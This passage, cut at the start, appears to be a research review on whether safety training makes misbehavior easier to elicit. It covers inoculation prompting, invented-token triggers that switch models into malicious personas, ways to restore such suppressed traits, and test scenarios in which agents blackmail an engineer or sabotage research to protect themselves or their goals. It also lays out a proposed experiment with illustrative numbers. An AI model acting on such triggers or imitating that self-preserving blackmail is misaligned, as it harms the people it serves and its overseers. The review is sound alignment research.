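Another experiment trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 innocuous biographical answers, which were all in an unusual format and together fit Adolf Hitler. When a question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with an inoculation prompt about playing unexpected characters nearly eliminated this in most runs. Putting the prompt back raised the rate to almost 100%, and even an instruction never to play unexpected characters often brought out the persona. A differently worded inoculation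 prompt was much safer, and only very similar prompts undid it.

The jump from 31% to nearly 100% shows that a protective measure can make a behavior easier to elicit, at least for someone who knows the prompt. However, inoculation is not training against a behavior. Every bad example in the data rewards the behavior when the instruction is present, so we should expect a strong link between the two. *Conditional misalignment* also cites a small experiment by Bejjani (2026) in which the prompts that best prevented emergent misalignment were also the strongest triggers afterward.

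Training on the model's own outputs removed part of the problem. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained it on those answers with the same instruction in place. Harmless prompts with similar wording no longer caused misalignment, and neither did prompts with the opposite meaning. The exact training prompt still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on wrong answers written by another model. This fits the explanation based on surprise, because a model already assigns high probability to its own answers. The method also helped with DeepSeek V3.1 but not with Qwen3 32B.

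Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek V3.1, the misalignment rate under the exact training prompt was 18.4% in the original experiment and 3.1% when the researchers included the reasoning that led to each wrong answer. Something else may have caused most of that drop, since the rate was 6.3% in a version with the reasoning removed.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Their training used the model's own outputs and included reasoning, the two conditions that reduced the side effects here.

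### A switch made from an invented word

Any user can type an English instruction, so two groups tried to tie bad behavior to a word that nobody can type. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter model. Before any chat training, they trained the base model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode marked by this token. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in every system prompt.

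Without the token, the finished model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents. With the token, its misalignment rose to about the other model's level under the same prompt. The effect was even clearer on a multiple-choice personality test, where the model scored low on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy without the token and near the top of the scale on all three with it. The token also lowered its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness. Harmless habits from the same training data, such as answering in German, appeared almost as often without the token as with it.

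Training can therefore make a single token switch a model between a mostly well-behaved character and a malicious one. But this doesn't show that ordinary safety training does the same, because O'Brien and colleagues rewarded bad advice whenever the token was present, while safety training is not meant to reward harmful answers under any condition. The link between the token and the misbehavior must have come from the fine-tuning on bad advice rather than from the documents. In control models, whose documents described only harmless behavior in the special mode, misalignment rose just as sharply when the token was present.

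The switch also leaked. The researchers replaced the token with ordinary English words that suggested a special mode.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on bad advice, all four prompts produced 0% risky advice and 2% broader misalignment. The method was also hard to reproduce in models of other sizes. It did not work consistently in a model with 30 billion parameters and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. Plain inoculation prompting did at least as well overall.

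Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, used an invented token as the cue, which made the behavior harder to trigger with ordinary English. They first trained only the two vectors that represent the token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then fine-tuned the model on the bad examples with this token as the entire system prompt, and deleted the token before release. After ordinary inoculation of Qwen3.6 27B with an English label, 32% of answers were misaligned when that label was typed. After inoculation with the invented token, typing the same English label made 0.1% of answers misaligned.

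The trait was still in the model, and putting the token back restored it. Africa and Holmes compared the model's activations under the token with its activations under about 1,040 typed prompts, and none of the prompts produced activations close to the token's on the sports and finance tasks. But an automated search with access to the weights brought the trait back in Gemma 4 31B almost as fully as in a model with an English label, and about half as fully in OLMo 3.1 32B. The search failed on Qwen. The training method failed to contain sycophancy and harassment.

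How easily the behavior can be elicited now depends on who is trying. A user who can only type prompts may not find one that works, while someone who has the deleted vectors, about 20 kilobytes of data, can restore the behavior at once. A single measure of how hard the behavior is to elicit would hide this difference.

A control experiment by Africa and Holmes bears more directly on the Waluigi conjecture. They trained models to name, recognize and compare dangerous advice under its ordinary English label, then inoculated them with that label. In five of six comparisons, typing the label produced more misalignment than it did without this preparation, and the average rate rose from 17.9% to 25.7%. But the preparation also trained the models to answer requests for dangerous advice with dangerous answers, so the increase doesn't show that teaching a model to recognize a behavior makes that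 behavior easier to elicit.

### Training on cases and training on reasons

If a model can learn to misbehave only when a cue is present, it can learn to limit its good behavior in the same way. Anthropic encountered this problem in tests that put an AI agent in a fictional dilemma, where it could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to stop doing this.

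| Added training data | Amount of text | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the assistant also reasons about ethics | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

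Training on cases like the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. This was true even of the larger dataset that cut the rate of misbehavior on the tests to 1%. The model trained on advice did best in the audits, although in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only talked about it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

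They conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than showing it the right action. Their best evidence is that the advice had to be well reasoned. The test rate rose to 19% when they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). But reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the test-like dilemmas with ethical reasoning didn't improve the audit results. The variety of the situations probably mattered too. In another experiment, test results improved faster when unused tools and more varied system prompts were added to ordinary safety training.

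Before this work, Claude's good behavior depended partly on a simple cue, its name. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story wasn't called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that its safety training, mostly chat conversations, had not covered agents with tools, so the model relied instead on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in dramatic stories. Wei and colleagues called this kind of failure mismatched generalization.

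Changing what the model had learned about AI characters helped, as this explanation predicts. The researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably, then gave it ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

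Anthropic's released models show the same contrast, though less clearly because they differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. In situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

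## What experiment would rule the effect out

To rule out the idea that training against a behavior makes it easier to elicit, researchers would have to give several versions of one model different amounts of that training, including none, and measure how much effort it takes to elicit the behavior from each. Existing experiments do only part of this. OpenAI used the right baseline, a helpful-only model, but compared levels of misalignment instead of the effort needed to elicit it. The rebound experiment varied the amount of training but did not include a version with none.

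Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment so far, in *DANGERLENS*. They gave three Qwen1.5 models safety training on 1,000 examples. They also trained a second copy of each model on 1,000 harmful examples before giving it the same safety training. Both copies gave almost no harmful answers on a standard test. When the researchers retrained them on equal numbers of harmful examples, the copies with earlier harmful training became harmful faster at first. Two models can therefore look equally safe on a test but differ in how quickly retraining makes them harmful. However, the experiment measured the effect of earlier harmful training, and it had no comparison model without safety training.

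*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared base models with chat models of the same size. In one reinforcement learning environment, two base models with 7 billion parameters readily learned harmful behavior, while the chat models showed little or none. This counts against the claim that safety training makes harmful behavior easier to elicit, but the direction of the effect depended on the environment, and base models are a rough baseline.

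### Four versions of one model

Researchers could test for the effect much more fully with a harmless behavior, such as mentioning the color blue in answers to questions unrelated to color. They could publish every attack, invite outsiders to find better ones and release all the models. A simple program could find most mentions of blue, so the results would depend less on another model's judgment.

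The questions must be about something other than color. A helpful-only model already says that the sky is blue whenever someone asks, so training could not make that answer easier to elicit. Getting the model to bring up blue while explaining tax law takes effort, and training could raise or lower that effort.

The experiment needs four kinds of model, all built from the same base:

- the untouched base model
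- a helpful-only version, trained on ordinary conversations
- copies of the helpful-only version trained to avoid blue, with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples
- copies of the helpful-only version trained on the same numbers of examples to avoid something unrelated, such as musical instruments

Every version in the experiment should start from the same base model, because small differences in pretraining can show up later in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the final part of their pretraining. They refused about equally often after supervised fine-tuning, then diverged under identical DPO training. The experiment would also need several training runs per version to separate the effect of the training from chance.

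Researchers would then increase the prompt length, the number of examples in the prompt, the number of fine-tuning steps or the strength of steering in small increments, and record how often each version mentions blue at each level. A full curve is better than a single point because the curves may cross. One version could mention blue less often than the others when prompts are short but more often when they are long.

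Methods already exist for measuring how easily prompts or training examples elicit a behavior. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) tested whether short prompts could make a model produce a chosen next word, and 10 tokens were enough for about 97% or more of the words. A single word is therefore too easy a target, so the experiment should require the model to bring up blue in half of its answers, with prompts that don't name the color. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability.

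Training a model to avoid blue can't test every version of the conjecture, because Nardo's argument works best for elaborate characters and avoiding blue doesn't involve one. A second experiment could train a cheerful assistant and measure how hard it is to elicit a gloomy one.

### What each claim predicts

| Claim | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reversal | A small fraction of the original training effort brings blue back | Every attack found in a thorough search takes about as much effort as the training did |
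| Lowered cost | The blue-avoiding copies need less effort than both the helpful-only version and the copies that avoid instruments | They need at least as much effort at every dose and by every measure |
| Created representation | A direction controls mentions of blue in the blue-avoiding copies, and no equivalent exists in the earlier versions | The same direction exists before the training and has the same effect |

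If the copies that avoid instruments also contain the new direction, training against any behavior may create a general control for avoidance.

Because a better attack may always turn up, researchers should search equally hard on every version of the model and test the best attack found for each version on all the others. The limits of the search matter too. In simple models of binary sequences, *Why is prompting hard?* (2025) found that the best prompt could suddenly become longer when the search allowed longer prompts.

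No experiment can exclude a tiny effect. Researchers should decide in advance what reduction in the effort needed to elicit the behavior would matter, for example 20%, and claim to have ruled out the effect only if their results, allowing for uncertainty, exclude a reduction that large.

### An invented result

The numbers below are made up. The last four columns give the effort needed to make the model mention blue in half of its answers.

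| Version | Blue without an attack | Prompt tokens | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning steps | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 2% | 18 | 20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Helpful-only | 1% | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Avoids instruments, 10,000 examples | 1% | 6 | 9 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Avoids blue, 100 examples | 0.3% | 9 | 14 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Avoids blue, 1,000 examples | 0.05% | 14 | 30 | 16 | 0.31 |
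| Avoids blue, 10,000 examples | 0.01% | 22 | 70 | 24 | 0.42 |

Suppose each training step uses ten examples, so the largest dose took 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning undoes it in 24 steps, only 14 more than the helpful-only version needs, which confirms that the training is easy to reverse.

Training the model to avoid blue did not lower the effort needed to elicit it. Every blue-avoiding copy needs more effort than the helpful-only version by all four measures, and the effort rises with the amount of that training. Using the base model as the baseline could suggest the opposite, because the base model needs a prompt of 18 tokens and the copy trained on 1,000 examples needs only 14. But that drop came from learning to follow instructions, which had already cut the length to 6 tokens before the model was trained to avoid blue.

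The verdict could change if the copy with the largest dose of training against blue needed only 5 fine-tuning steps to bring blue back. The training would then have made blue easier to restore by retraining, even though it had made blue harder to elicit with prompts.

### Confounds and controls

Any further training may make a model better at following strange prompts. The copies trained to avoid instruments control for this, since they received the same amount of extra training. If they also become easier to push toward blue, the cause is not training against blue in particular.

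Fine-tuning can also look fast because the model is learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that learning a format produces an early burst of improvement, separate from learning the ability. The experiment should therefore train every version of the model on the answer format, using neutral examples, before counting steps.

Training might make a direction easier to find without increasing its effect on behavior. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compared an internal safety signal with behavior in 14 models. A copy of Gemma 2 9B modified to remove its refusals still had a strong signal, yet it complied with all the harmful test requests, compared with 5% for the original.

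Researchers should measure how hard the information is to find separately from how strongly it affects the model's behavior. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures the difficulty by the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the activations. To compare the effect on behavior, researchers can add the same direction to every version of the model at the same relative strength. They should also mix the training examples with unrelated conversations, because training on a few narrow examples can leave artificial traces that make internal methods look unrealistically effective. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added ten times as much unrelated data for this reason in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

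A model may also comply uselessly, for instance by repeating "blue" forever. A control for this comes from *The Jailbreak Tax*, which measured how much of a model's original accuracy each jailbreak lost:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

In the color experiment, an answer should count only if it mentions blue and also answers the question correctly. The most damaging attack removed 92% of a model's accuracy, which would take a model from 94% correct to under 8%. Fine-tuning and prompts with many examples reduced accuracy only slightly, and an attack's success rate was a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy.

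Finally, a model may recognize the test. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that claims about such recognition need explicit conditions and scoring rules. A model has little reason to hide an interest in blue, but it could learn to avoid the color only in conversations that resemble its training. Researchers should also look for blue in unrelated work, such as long summaries and emails. If a copy avoids blue on the test questions but not elsewhere, the test overstates what the training achieved.

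### Models told not to mention something

People told not to think of a white bear may think of it more, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. Several studies have looked for a similar effect in AI models, but most put the prohibition in the prompt and don't change the weights, so they can't show what training against a behavior does. For example, *Do not think about pink elephant!* (2024) reports that image generators may draw what the prompt tells them to leave out.

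*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 5,000 prompts that prohibited a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. It reports rebound in most of the models, but little or none in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The main measure compares the prohibited word's probability after a given amount of distracting text with its probability after the largest amount. A word might be more likely soon after it appears in a prompt even without a prohibition, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

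Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5 7B the same 2,500 questions with and without an instruction to avoid the obvious answer. When told to avoid it, the model still used the forbidden word 5% of the time if the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and 44% of the time if that probability was at least 80%.

The instruction made the word more likely in 27% of the prompts where the model failed to obey and 13% of those where it obeyed. Sorting prompts by outcome exaggerates this difference, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word appears. Across Rana's failures and successes combined, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of about 56 percentage points for the very likely words and hardly changed it for the unlikely ones. The instruction backfired on some prompts, but there was no general rebound.

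*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) includes a control in which the model was told to avoid an unrelated concept. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned the concept of interest in 12.3% of answers under this control, in 10.0% with no prohibition, and in none when told to avoid it. Under that instruction, the concept was still easier to detect in the activations than when the prompt didn't involve it, but generally harder than when the prompt asked for it. A strong rebound would have made the concept easier to detect when the prompt prohibited it than when the prompt asked for it.

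*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) measured the effects of prompting and training separately. Telling a 7-billion-parameter chat model to avoid a topic slightly raised its rate of mentioning it, from 33% to 36%, but a 13-billion-parameter model showed no such increase. The researchers then used DPO to train the models to obey such prohibitions. After training, the smaller model's rate was 17% when the prompt contained the prohibition and 34% when it didn't, about the same as before, and general performance held steady. Training therefore made the behavior rarer when it was forbidden. However, the researchers trained the models to obey any prohibition rather than to avoid one topic, and they didn't measure how hard the topic was to elicit again.

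Training examples that display a bad behavior can teach it even when they carry a warning. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on insecure code labeled "do not use". The model then wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% after training on similar code without warnings and 16.7% before training. The percentages are consistent with only 30 answers per condition, so the warning may have had some effect. Every answer from the model trained on warnings also included a warning, which suggests it had learned to reproduce the whole pattern. Training on labeled examples of a behavior is still training toward it, so the blue-avoiding examples should leave blue out.

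Cywiński and colleagues trained models never to say a secret word, which sounds similar to the color experiment. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined a model of this kind whose word was "smile" and found that training had made related words such as "photos" and "selfies" more likely. This could be rebound, but it could also be because the training rewarded the model for giving hints about the word.

### Why one checkpoint is not enough

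Finding the component that controls refusal in one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) shows how that checkpoint refuses after its particular training, but another model may refuse differently. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction that controlled refusal in GPT-OSS-20B. Removing the usual direction stopped only 4% of refusals, and removing another stopped 88% only by making the answers incoherent. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the attention heads most closely linked to refusal were in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen models, but spread across much earlier layers in Gemma.

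The order of the pretraining data can matter. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models to refuse a harmless copying task. Refusal relied on the components that had been most important for the task after pretraining, and these components differed with the order of the data. The training stage matters too, as Labunets found when removing OLMo's refusal direction.

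Testing whether training made a forbidden behavior easier or harder to elicit requires comparing the trained model with a version of the same model that never had the training, and repeating the comparison on several base models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did a different test. It translated a refusal direction from an ordinary language model into the activations of Mamba, a model with no attention heads. Removing the translated direction stopped Mamba from refusing, while removing a random one did not. This is evidence that refusal has something in common across models, but it doesn't show how training changed the ease of eliciting the behavior in either one.
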